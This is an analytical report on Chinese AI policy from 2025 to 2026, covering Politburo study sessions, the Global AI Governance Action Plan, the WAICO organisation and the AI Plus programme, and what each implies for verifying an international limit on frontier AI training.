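By 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model comparable to the leading American ones that was trained with about one-eleventh of the computing, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*. The article credits DeepSeek with strengthening Beijing's faith in gains from better software. The computing figure comes from the trade press and should be treated with caution. If it held generally, a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would allow a developer to train a model that previously took 1.1 × 10²⁷, and a treaty on compute would have to lower its ceiling often.

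Analysts differed on what DeepSeek had changed. Trivium China argued in *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) that DeepSeek's success had pushed AI to the top of the technology agenda. It predicted a wave of state support, much of which local officials would waste on local favourites. Kristy Loke thought that Xi had kept to the existing strategy, in which the government supports companies but does not pick AGI champions. These views are compatible, since a government can spend more on the same policy.

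The 2025 session also took place under American pressure. Earlier in April, Washington had begun to require licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. The AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips, was due to take effect in May, though the Trump administration later dropped it. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's forum, saw Xi's passage on chips as a direct response to these policies. He also thought that Chinese leaders increasingly suspected the United States of racing to AGI to gain a decisive advantage and use it. If he is right, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to want reliable checks on American laboratories, even while they talked about factories at home.

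The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an eminent but somewhat old-fashioned choice. He is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, where he helped found an institute in 1986 that Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* describes as China's first dedicated AI research institute. He also started a national contest for driverless cars. Zheng specializes in computer vision and pattern recognition, and Helen Toner took his selection as a further sign that the Politburo had no special interest in large language models.

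That seems a little too strong, because the Party may simply have wanted a senior figure who could explain the whole field. Four days after the session, Xi visited an incubator for large-model companies in Shanghai, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (2026).

### What Xi asked for in 2025

The official theme of the 2025 session was "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI, so regulation was now part of the topic. Under the three-part headline slogan, officials were to persist in self-reliance, give prominence to applications (突出应用导向) and keep AI's development healthy and orderly. CSIS translated the second part as "application-oriented approaches", and CSET translated it as "strongly oriented toward applications".

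In 2018 Xi had already wanted AI to follow a path "guided by demand and driven by the market", which is much the same idea. Loke connects the slogan with Xi's "Four Orientations" of 2020, which she describes as putting economic value at the centre of science policy. But the first of the four is the world frontier of science and technology, and the economy is second. Being application-oriented mostly means having a use in mind, and it does not require researchers or companies to give up frontier research.

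Xi began his detailed instructions with research, as he had in 2018. He said that to get ahead in AI, China had to achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. It should concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, and build a combined system of the two that no foreign government could cut off. He also wanted AI to change the way scientists work and to speed up discovery in every field. Scientific research is an application of AI, but one where a better model might matter a great deal even if few firms used it.

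After praising China's progress, Xi said that shortcomings remained in basic theory and key core technologies. CSET's translation of the Xinhua readout omits this sentence and keeps only the next one, on facing disparities. Sinocism has the full Chinese text with an English translation. Leaders rarely publicize weakness for no reason, so the admission is more informative than the praise. It is not conclusive, because it also helps to justify spending on domestic chips, and Xi had already told officials in 2018 to watch their shortcomings.

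To close the gaps, Xi called for using the "new type of nationwide system" (新型举国体制). In the older version, which produced China's atomic bomb and first satellite, the state set the goal and commanded the people and money to reach it. In the new version, the state still concentrates resources on strategic problems but leaves more of the innovation to companies and the market. For AI, Xi wanted companies to lead a network of universities, research institutes and users. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the top leadership had explicitly backed companies for that role. Xi applied the phrase to AI development in general, and the most specific tasks he named were chips and software, although the phrase could also describe a crash programme for AGI.

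Xi sounded more confident about applications. He listed China's advantages as plentiful data, a complete range of industries, many places to use AI and a huge market. He called for using AI to upgrade traditional industries and open up new ones. He said the government should help through tax policy, procurement, intellectual property rules and access to public facilities, and should plan the construction of computing infrastructure. He also wanted AI taught at every stage of schooling.

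Risk now had its own paragraph. Xi said AI brought both unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks and challenges. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, noted that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented". I would give more weight to the specific request for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, because the adjective was balancing the same word applied to opportunities. Wagner and Zhou traced similar mechanisms to China's 2021 guidelines on AI ethics and to the national emergency plan revised in February 2025.

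Xi did not say which dangers he meant. An early-warning system could look for models that help people make weapons, or for rumours made with AI. The first kind of system would be much more useful to foreign inspectors.

At the end of the readout, Xi called AI a potential "international public good" and promised to help developing countries build up their technology. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment traced the phrase to the Venice Statement of 2024, issued at a meeting of Western and Chinese scientists on AI safety. Xi also wanted governments to agree soon on a widely accepted framework of rules and standards. Bishop thought the passage read like a clever reply to the Diffusion rule, since Washington was rationing AI chips while Beijing offered to share. Xi did not mention inspections or limits on training, and his promise to spread the technology does not commit China to either.

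| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Gain the initiative in global technological competition and find new sources of growth | Gain the initiative and an advantage in AI; renew old industries and start new ones |
| Frontier research | Front rank in theory; core technologies in China's own hands | Breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools; domestic chips and software; AI for science |
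| Applications | All sectors of the economy, public services and policing | In the headline slogan; companies lead, drawing on China's data and market |
| Risk | Short passage on prevention, law and ethics | Part of the official topic; own paragraph, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| International role | Competition only | Public good, help for the Global South, shared rules and standards |

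In 2025 Xi asked China to get ahead in AI and made breakthroughs in research a condition of doing so, although the slogan alone could suggest that Beijing cares about applications and is content to let others lead at the frontier. He wanted China to 占领先机、赢得优势, which CSET's translators rendered as seizing the critical moment and winning "superiority", and Bishop as seizing the initiative and gaining "the advantage". Both translations mean getting ahead, but "superiority" suggests an arms race, while "advantage" could be commercial, and the Chinese word 优势 covers both.

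### Since April 2025

No later study session is known to have been about AI. CSIS's list runs to the 27th session of the current Politburo, in July 2026. It lacks the 26th, but United Daily News counted only two AI sessions that July, so the missing one was probably about something else. No session after the 27th was known as of early December.

AI also came up at sessions on other subjects. In November 2025 Xi spoke about governing the internet and asked for clear rules for labelling AI-made content. United Daily News reported that *Qiushi* published the speech only a year later. The session of 30 January 2026 was on future industries, and its lecturer, Yu Xiaohui, came from a government research institute for information technology. Xi again called for the nationwide system and for seizing the commanding heights of technology and industry, according to United Daily News's report of the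 readout, which did not mention AI by name.

On 11 February 2026 the State Council instead devoted a full study session to AI, chaired by Premier Li Qiang and described in ECNS's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). Li asked for large-scale commercial use, better coordination of data, computing power and electricity, and early planning for new technical approaches. The lecturer, Zhou Bowen, heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which builds large models. If the choice of Zheng suggested that the leaders had little interest in such models, the choice of Zhou suggests that this had changed, at least among the ministers.

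The Politburo's study session of 30 July 2026 was on the armed forces, and an officer from the Central Military Commission's planning office gave the lecture. Xinhua reported that Xi called for more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology and for gradually building an "intelligent" military system. He said that combat effectiveness was always the test of military modernisation. The Politburo also met that day to plan economic work for the rest of the year. According to the People's Daily app, it called for deeper implementation of AI Plus, new forms of the "intelligent economy" and better AI governance.

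## The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025

China had a foreign policy for AI before Xi spoke to the Politburo about shared rules in April 2025. He announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its export controls on AI chips. The announcement came at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The Initiative is a short statement of principles that Chinese diplomats still use. China (2025) submitted the text to a United Nations (UN) commission on science and technology in November 2025.

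The Global AI Governance Action Plan opens by describing both the huge opportunities of AI and its hard-to-predict risks, and asks governments to give development and security equal weight. It calls for AI that always stays under human control, asks the major powers to be prudent with military AI, and backs UN talks on an international institution to govern the technology. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures", the usual Chinese phrase for American sanctions and export controls.

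Chinese officials tried to turn such principles into tasks with the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which they released on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Three days earlier, the White House had published its own AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race". The Chinese plan was probably not a reply, because the conference had a fixed date and officials are unlikely to have written 13 points in three days.

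China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English version as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Like other foreign ministry statements, the plan is not binding. It has no signatories or deadlines, and it assigns no tasks to particular ministries or countries. Most sentences begin with "we need to", "we support" or "we encourage".

### The thirteen points

Eight of the 13 points are mainly about building and using AI. The plan calls for adoption worldwide (point 1) and new places to apply "AI Plus" (point 2). China was therefore promoting this slogan abroad a month before the State Council issued its detailed opinions at home. The plan lists factories, shops, hospitals, schools, farms, poverty relief and driverless cars as areas for using AI (point 3). It also calls for more clean power, networks, data centres and computing power (point 4), efficiency standards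 for AI's energy and water use (point 7), and public services to lead in using AI (point 9).

The Action Plan proposes cross-border open-source communities whose developers share code and technical documents (point 5). The sharing would cover only "non-sensitive technology resources", which leaves each government free to decide what is sensitive. The plan also suggests sharing data on a global platform and building datasets jointly, while protecting privacy (point 6).

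Points 11 and 12 are mostly about the UN and poorer countries. In point 11, the plan supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In point 12, it encourages the leading AI countries to help poorer ones build infrastructure, set up joint laboratories and train people. It also mentions "supply-demand matchmaking events", where Chinese companies would presumably be among the suppliers. Point 13 invites companies and think tanks to take part in governance. The remaining points are 8, on standards, and 10, on safety.

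### The safety provisions

Some of these measures would be useful to anyone trying to verify a limit on frontier training, though none would be enough.

| Measure | What the drafters ask for | Use in checking a training limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and evaluation | A system for testing AI risks, and regular assessment of public-sector AI | Reveals what a model can do, if the developer submits it |
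| Risk classification | "Categorized and tiered" management | Could put heavier duties on the largest models, but the plan has no tiers |
| Traceability | Systems for tracing AI services, to prevent misuse | Links an output to a provider, with no record of the training run |
| Information sharing | Exchange of information on risks and threats | Could include warnings, but each state chooses what to share |
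| Emergency response | Preparation for AI safety threats | Useful mainly after something has gone wrong |
| Standards | Work through the international standards bodies | Could settle how to measure compute or test a model |
| Mutual recognition | Platforms for accepting one another's safety assessments | Each state would rely on tests that the other had run |

In trade, mutual recognition usually removes checks, though it is the proposal that sounds closest to verification. If China and Malaysia recognise each other's safety assessments, for example, a Malaysian regulator accepts a Chinese laboratory's certificate without repeating the test. This works when the governments already trust each other's laboratories. The plan mentions mutual recognition in the passage on helping developing countries, between joint laboratories and training courses, so the drafters probably had trade in mind.

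Point 4 proposes a "unified computing power standard system", probably so that data centres can work together. A treaty that limited training runs to 10²⁶ operations would also need a shared standard for counting them, because chips can do many more operations per second at low numerical precision than at high precision. Without one, two honest governments could arrive at totals for the same training run that differ several-fold.

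The Action Plan sets no limit on AI training, by compute threshold or otherwise. It gives states no way to check one another's compliance, and it does not provide for inspections, declarations of large training runs or a complaints procedure. In the English text, the word "training" appears only in passages about training data and about teaching people. Under the plan, governments would build and standardise computing power.

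The lack of a proposed limit in the plan, like the missing mention of AGI in the Politburo readout, is weak evidence of what China's leaders think or would accept in a negotiation. The White House did not propose a limit in its plan that week either, and neither did the 28 countries, including China and the United States, that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. The lack of a limit does show that China had not publicly offered one by July 2025, so nobody could later accuse it of breaking a promise to accept one.

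The changes since 2023 are slightly more informative. The Action Plan has no sentence on military AI, and it replaces the demand that AI always remain under human control with the general word "controllability". The drafters may have lost interest in these subjects, or they may have thought them out of place at a conference that is also a trade fair.

Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, who attended the Shanghai conference a year later, writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that people close to the regulators told him "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. A Chinese testing system built on that definition might check whether a chatbot avoids forbidden political topics but not whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Graylin thought that proposals about AI escaping human control would not gain support in Beijing,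 but that cooperation against hackers and makers of biological or chemical weapons might.

Paul Triolo heard a more encouraging view at the same conference, where a leading AI safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on safety could have been the researcher's own. The regulators' daily work may differ from Xi's speech, and inspectors would have to deal with the regulators.

### Sovereignty, the UN and equal access

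The Action Plan mentions national sovereignty twice, in its opening principles and in its passage on the UN. A sovereign state can still consent to inspections by treaty. China already accepts international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it allows the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into civilian nuclear plants that it has offered for inspection. But China would object to inspections it had not agreed to, especially at undeclared sites, where they would be most useful.

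Respect for sovereignty would also make refusals harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country is cheating, and that a cheating country would refuse a visit 90% of the time and an honest one 20% of the time. A refusal would then raise the probability of cheating to 33%. If honest countries refused 60% of the time, because everyone accepted sovereignty as a good enough reason, a refusal would raise it only to 14%.

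The principle that the UN should be the "main channel" for AI governance could make verification easier or harder. Beijing could admit inspectors from third countries who worked for an international agency more easily than it could admit Americans. But if the inspectors reported a violation to the Security Council, China or the United States could veto the response. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, thinks the UN's current AI initiatives cannot produce binding regulation. Beijing could also use the principle to turn down a bilateral arrangement with Washington, although it agreed to a bilateral AI dialogue in September 2026.

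Several people in Shanghai told Graylin, unprompted, that they liked the idea of an IAEA-style standard for safety evaluation, perhaps linked to the UN. This is encouraging but easy to overstate, because they supported a counterpart to the IAEA's safety standards, most of which are advisory. The agency's inspections, which check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, are separate.

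Of the plan's principles, equal access is the hardest to reconcile with a limit on training. The plan aims to spread computing power and remove barriers to technology, and a ceiling would seem unfair to countries that have not yet built a frontier model. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed a similar complaint by giving states without nuclear weapons a right to peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting inspections. China could ask for a similar deal, such as an end to chip controls in exchange for inspections, but Washington would probably consider that a very large concession.

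More access also means more places to inspect. If the country in the earlier example had 200 data centres instead of 50, the chance that ten random visits catch the illegal run would fall from 10% to 2.5%, and inspectors would need 40 visits to get back to 10%.

Open-source releases would help a little. When a company publishes a model, foreign researchers can download it and measure its abilities without permission. But they cannot learn from it exactly how much compute the company used, or whether the company has a stronger model it hasn't released.

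### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body on the day officials released the Action Plan, according to *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (Cao, 2025). About a year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Foreign Minister Wang Yi for China, signed the founding agreement of that body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

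According to the ministry's later account, eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the ministry counted 38 founding members. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India or any member of the G7 or the European Union. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, repeats a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members hold nearly half the world's population. That looks too high without India, and a rough count gives about 40%.

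The agreement restricts WAICO to civilian AI, so a frontier model trained by a military laboratory would fall outside its remit. In his article-by-article reading, Magliveras lists the organisation's functions as matching supply with demand among members, building up their AI skills, coordinating strategies and technical standards, encouraging open source, and supporting governance through the UN. The list does not include inspecting or monitoring members.

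WAICO's powers are also modest. It has a Secretariat and a Council in which each member has one vote. The Council decides by consensus. If that fails, it decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 could then carry a decision if everyone present voted. (Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would suffice among 29 members, but the rule as he describes it gives 14.) China could be outvoted, as could the United States if it joined.

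In a column for the newspaper Kommersant, *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), Anna Sytnik (2026), a member of the BRICS–Russia Expert Council, notes that WAICO has no permanent body of independent technical experts and no compulsory arbitration. Members settle disputes by consultation and can leave with a year's notice. WAICO's Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could add a technical committee later, but giving inspectors a right of entry would require members to consent to much more than they have signed.

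The organisation has moved quickly towards operation since the agreement was signed. Beijing Daily (2026) published the decision of the Standing Committee of China's legislature to ratify the agreement on 6 November. According to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that China was the first to ratify it. Guo said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. Russia's government accepted the agreement by 18 November, the broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported.

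The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, and it is not clear when it got the third. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business site, dates both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it to 26 November, but that date may well apply only to the decree.

Members had meanwhile met in Beijing for the first time. The Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran's delegates there proposed a department for AI ethics, criticised the military use of AI, and asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models. Because the organisation's members mostly want more computing power, they are unlikely to negotiate a limit on it there.

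### The cooperation plan of July 2026

On 17 July 2026, the day after the signing ceremony, China's planning agency, the NDRC, and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI. Its eight areas include data, access to computing power, open source, applications and the training of people, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). None of those five is about safety, though the plan calls for the global open-source ecosystem to be secure and well governed. It also calls for deeper cooperation under AI Plus and more help for developing countries.

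The choice of the NDRC as lead agency suggests that Beijing's planners see this cooperation largely as an extension of their domestic programme to other countries. The NDRC also drafted Internet Plus, and global cooperation is one of the six actions in the AI Plus opinions. SESEC lists advancing "AI+" by matching supply and demand as one of WAICO's three priorities.

Graylin reports that at the conference that week Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Sytnik adds that 30 countries would receive a Chinese weather-warning system. A thousand training places a year is a small number for the whole developing world. The larger commitments will probably come through companies that sell or give away data centres and models.

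### A development agenda or a bid for influence

Supporters of the development reading start from what poor countries lack. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from a Fudan University team, argues that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and models, and that other countries could spend decades supplying data, buying products and following rules they had no part in writing. The team wants China to help these countries build capacity, such as local computing, models in their own languages and the ability to evaluate AI for safety, because equipment and short courses alone would leave them dependent.

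This is close to what those governments say they want. Before the first UN Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, most non-government groups ranked safety first in their submissions, but governments gave priority to capacity building, according to Graylin. Chinese companies also have useful technology to offer. DeepSeek's open models are free to download, and the Fudan team describes a Malaysian company that runs them on Chinese AI chips. Beijing also recommends to others much the same policy it follows at home, which makes the agenda harder to dismiss as propaganda.

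The argument that WAICO is a means of gaining influence is based on who would gain from that help. Sytnik sees WAICO as continuing Beijing's long campaign to spread Chinese standards by proposing rules, placing its experts in standards bodies and writing its requirements into contracts and aid. The headquarters is in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the depositary of the treaty. With the Council's approval, WAICO can take money from governments, companies and individuals, and the agreement doesn't limit the share that can come from a single donor.

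Influence of this kind could grow without any plot. For example, a health ministry might adopt a free Chinese model and send officials to a course in China, where they learn Chinese safety tests. The officials might then use those tests when they write purchasing rules, because they are the tests they know. A few years later, the country might vote in an international standards body for the standard its systems already meet. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion article in The Business Times, similarly argues that Waico can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority.

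In a commentary on Ludovika, a Hungarian university's site, one critic also found almost nothing about human rights in the members' statements on WAICO. Beijing's openness may have limits too. Graylin cites July 2026 reports by Reuters and the Financial Times that the authorities were considering tighter controls on exports of advanced models. But laboratory leaders told him they had felt no pressure to close their models, so the government may be divided or may be considering a narrower restriction.

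Other governments have been cautious so far. Only seven of the 11 members of BRICS, the group of emerging economies, have signed the WAICO agreement, according to Sytnik. In their September 2026 declaration, BRICS members welcomed the Shanghai conference but did not mention the new organisation. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led technology coalition, and officials in Washington have drafted a warning that countries that join both could lose their place in Pax Silica.

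Graylin judges that the competitive reading is right about Beijing's intent and the cooperative reading is right about what WAICO does. That seems fair, since a government can want other countries both to benefit from AI and to depend on its technology, and the same project often serves both aims. Staffing and money will be better evidence than speeches, especially whether foreigners get senior posts in the Secretariat and whether the Council ever adopts a standard that Chinese companies dislike.

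On either reading, China has little reason to use WAICO to find out what American laboratories are training, since the United States is not a member. The influence reading suggests that China might bargain hard over testing standards in a separate negotiation with the United States. If a treaty relied on tests to decide which models were too dangerous, China would want a large part in writing them, and it could propose standards that dozens of governments already used.

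## The AI Plus Opinions of August 2025 and their execution to December 2026

The State Council finished its opinions on AI Plus on 21 August 2025 and published them on 26 August as Document No. 11 of that year. They were the first national document on what the programme covered. They listed six fields in which people should use AI and eight kinds of support, such as data and computing power, that users would need. The State Council told the NDRC, the planning agency, to coordinate the work.

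### The six actions and their targets

Each field has its own "action", made up mostly of encouragement. One measure from each gives an idea of the range.

| Action | One measure |
| --- | --- |
| Science and technology | Build open, shared scientific datasets for training research models |
| Industry | Use AI in crop breeding, and develop smart farm machinery, drones and robots |
| Consumption | Develop AI phones and computers, connected cars and smart home devices |
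| Well-being | Introduce AI-assisted diagnosis and health assistants that everyone can use |
| Governance | Use AI to run and supervise bidding for public contracts |
| Global cooperation | Help countries in the Global South build their own AI capabilities |

The State Council also encouraged virtual teachers, AI companionship, software for the carbon market and new research methods in philosophy. Under the governance action, it called for better early warning in public security and more use of AI "in maintaining and shaping national security", so the programme still covers security although it leaves out the army. The list is long enough that a province can usually relabel something it was already doing as part of the programme.

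Document No. 11 has only two numerical targets. The penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Chinese wording adds 等, roughly "and the like", which leaves the list open. Smart terminals include AI phones, computers, cars, robots and wearable devices. Intelligent agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user with some independence. The percentages refer to these products, not to firms or the whole economy.

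It also did not say what the percentage measures, which determines whether the targets are easy to meet. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's innovation department, said in July 2026 that AI phones and computers would probably outsell ordinary ones that year for the first time, as Zhu and Zhang (2026) reported in *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%*. If officials count new sales, 70% by the end of 2027 is within reach, and buyers who never open the AI assistant would still count. If they count people, 70% is far off. Companies shipped a little over 100 million smart devices in 2025 and, according to Global Times (2026), more than 100 million in the first half of 2026. Even if each of those 200 million devices went to a different person in China, they would reach only about one person in seven.

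The goal for 2035 is for China to have fully entered a new stage of the "intelligent economy and smart society" (the Chinese text uses the same adjective, 智能, for both), with no numerical target. The year comes from the Party's general timetable, which sets 2035 as the date for basically achieving socialist modernisation.

### The eight supports

The eight supports are models, data, computing power, help for application developers, open source, skilled people, law and finance, and safety. The passages on models and computing power matter most to a foreign reader worried about frontier AI. The State Council told officials to "support multi-path technology exploration and underlying model architecture innovation", meaning research on designs other than those behind today's large language models. It also asked for "more efficient model training and inference methods". For computing power, it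 wanted domestic AI chips and told officials to "accelerate breakthroughs and engineering execution in ultra-large-scale intelligent computing cluster technology". In the passage on skilled people, it encouraged them to explore AI's "uncharted territories", much as Xi had urged scientists to enter no man's land in 2018.

Some analysts read these passages as setting goals for AGI. Even if that reading is wrong, the programme for spreading AI includes much of what a frontier laboratory would need, such as ultra-large training clusters, which a hospital using AI to read scans would not need to own.

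The rest of the Opinions is closer to Internet Plus. The State Council wanted companies to sell models and agents as services, universities to give course credit for open-source work, and technology firms to keep staff with stock options. It asked for more long-term "patient capital" from investors and for full use of government procurement, but specified no amounts. It also wanted rules that tolerate trial and error, presumably so that officials would dare to approve projects that might fail.

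Document No. 11 sets no AI adoption quota for any province and no penalty for missing the 70% target. By December 2026, Beijing had not added a provincial scorecard for adoption like the one for carbon.

### Manufacturing and energy

Ministries filled in the details field by field. For manufacturing, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other agencies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). By 2027 they wanted three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in factories, along with 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical applications that other firms could copy. They also planned to name 1,000 companies as examples for others and to develop two or three firms with enough global influence to dominate their "ecosystems".

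Under the scheme, a team of experts might visit a small factory's industrial park and match the factory with a company that sells AI services. The company would adapt an existing model to the factory's data, for example so that it can recognise bad welds in camera images. The local government would cover part of the bill with a "compute voucher" or "model voucher". If the system worked, officials would add it to their list of typical applications and promote it to similar factories.

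MIIT's targets are all counts of products. The ministry could certify a thousand industrial agents without any factory making more or better goods. It set no target for productivity or for the share of manufacturers using AI. On the same day in January that it posted the plan, MIIT released another, for combining AI with the industrial internet, which does set a target for firms. That plan calls for at least 50,000 companies to upgrade their industrial networks by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China unveils plan to deepen integration of industrial internet, AI* (2026).

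MIIT also used its manufacturing plan to support breakthroughs in high-end training chips and to set up laboratories for "world models", AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will respond to an action. A warehouse robot could use such a model. Many researchers also think world models are a possible route to more general AI, so the ministry was again addressing both practical uses and more advanced AI in one document.

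The NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued the energy plan, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (NDRC, 2025). The two agencies repeated the application-oriented slogan of Xi's April 2025 study session and asked for at least five specialised large models in power grids, power generation, coal, and oil and gas by 2027. They also asked for at least ten demonstration projects, 100 typical applications and 100 technical standards. Their goal is for China's AI for energy to be at a world-leading level by 2030. The uses include predicting equipment failures, matching wind and solar power with demand, and replacing people in dangerous jobs in coal mines and on offshore rigs.

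AI adoption should be easier in energy than in manufacturing. State-owned companies run China's grids and most of its oil and coal production, and the NDRC addressed its plan to them. They can afford long projects, and their managers answer to the government. Manufacturing has hundreds of thousands of firms, most of them private, whose owners will buy AI only if they expect it to pay.

### Pilot bases, state companies and money

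A new industrial technology often works in the laboratory but fails in a factory with bad lighting and old machines. National AI pilot bases are meant to help with the stage between the two. At these bases, developers share computing power, data and test equipment, try out systems under realistic conditions, and turn what works into standards. China had more than 30 such bases by mid-2026. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) describes one for industrial software that the company Inspur Yunzhou is building in Jinan, with 20 demonstration applications planned. Its technical head wants to take Chinese industrial software from "usable" to easy to use.

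State-owned companies act as customers for AI developers. By July 2026 the NDRC had got them to open more than 1,000 "scenarios", specific tasks that outside developers may try to automate. A developer of mining software, for example, needs a mine to collect data in and a first buyer, and a state coal company can provide both. On 3 November Wang explained that the NDRC would begin with work that is dangerous, dirty or exhausting, such as mining, work at height and disaster relief, according to IThome (2026), a Chinese technology news site. This is a sensible place to start for a government worried about jobs, since few people will mind if that kind of work is automated.

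It is harder to find out how much money is behind this. The best local figures come from Hefei, a centre for speech technology in Anhui province and the home of the AI company iFlytek. The city spent 2.167 billion yuan, about $325 million, on special AI funding between 2021 and 2025, according to a 2026 report by the National Bureau of Statistics. In 2025 reviewers recommended 23 of its projects for provincial subsidies worth about 17 million yuan, an average of about 740,000 yuan each. Grants of that size pay for cameras and software on production lines and are too small to train a frontier model.

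Local governments moved quickly and in their own directions, as they had with Internet Plus. Shanghai's economic commission and two other city agencies dated their plan, *上海市加快推动“AI+制造”发展的实施方案* (2025), ten days before the State Council finished Document No. 11. They wanted 3,000 manufacturers to use AI within three years. In December 2025, Chongqing's economic and information commission (2025) followed with a plan, citing Document No. 11 as its authority. But the plan's main percentage targets for 2027 are for 90% of larger firms to use digital design tools and 75% of key production steps to be numerically controlled. Both technologies are much older than large language models, and a factory could have either without using AI.

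Wenzhou, a port city with plenty of nuclear and renewable electricity, began selling tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill the use of their models. Its officials describe this as moving from exporting power to exporting digital services. The city also runs a platform where small firms can rent more than 100 models.

### From the five-year plan to the warning against bubbles

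In March 2026 the fifteenth five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, called for the full implementation of AI Plus. That month, Premier Li proposed a new form of the "intelligent economy" in his government work report. People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) notes that the term had not appeared in a work report before, although the State Council had used it in Document No. 11. Li asked for faster adoption of smart devices and agents and for large-scale commercial use of AI in key industries.

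Zhu Songchun hosted the People's Daily programme behind that article. He directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and wants machines that act on their own values. On the programme he praised a community AI assistant in Chongqing and a weather-warning system for poor countries. His example shows that a researcher can work towards general AI and promote AI Plus at the same time, and may have good career reasons to do so.

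Planners are promoting diffusion while keeping their older practice of backing whole industries, which follows the theory of leading sectors. At the NDRC's November briefing, covered in China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Ren Zhongbao said that six emerging "pillar" industries, including chips, aerospace and biomedicine, would grow from almost 6 trillion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 trillion by 2030. That requires growth of about 11% a year.

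On 9 October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued guidelines on new quality productive forces. Because the Party leadership signed them, they carry more authority than Document No. 11. According to *China rolls out 19 measures for new quality productive forces* (Tao and Ma, 2026), they contain 19 tasks in five areas, and their core indicator is a large rise in total factor productivity. AI Plus takes up most of the tenth task, and the leaders also wanted AI to change how scientists work. *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (National Law Review, 2026) summarises the tenth task, which covers renewing old industries, AI phones and humanoid robots, and pilot bases. The task also covers breakthroughs in basic theory, and the monitoring, warning and emergency systems that Xi requested in April 2025.

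Reuters (2026) reported that China's leaders told officials to avoid bubbles, blind investment and "swarm-like" rushes into high technology, and that officials responsible for major losses would be held accountable. Beijing had warned provinces against overinvestment since Internet Plus, but the threat to individuals makes this warning stronger. There was some reason for the warning, since racks in China's computing centres were only 71.4% occupied at the end of June 2026, according to MIIT figures in Sing Tao Headline's *国产AI下载量突破100亿次 机械人销量占全球70%* (2026).

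Under the two documents, a mayor faces no threat of punishment if his factories are slow to adopt AI, but he may lose his job if he wastes a fortune on an unnecessary data centre. The tolerance for failed experiments in Document No. 11 still applies, but a cautious mayor would probably choose a few cheap and visible applications over anything resembling a frontier laboratory. Local governments may therefore favour applications for reasons that have little to do with views in Beijing about AGI.

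A week later, on 16 October, Li chaired a State Council meeting that heard a progress report on AI Plus. The readout, in Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), calls AI a "key factor" shaping the future and says officials should drive innovation through practical use. The reasoning is that factories produce problems and data, which developers then use to improve their models. On this view adoption improves the technology, so a government that holds it still wants good models. The ministers based the approach on China's complete range of industries, its many places to use AI and its engineering skill. In Document No. 11 the State Council had also counted abundant data among China's strengths, but the October readout mentions data only as something to increase.

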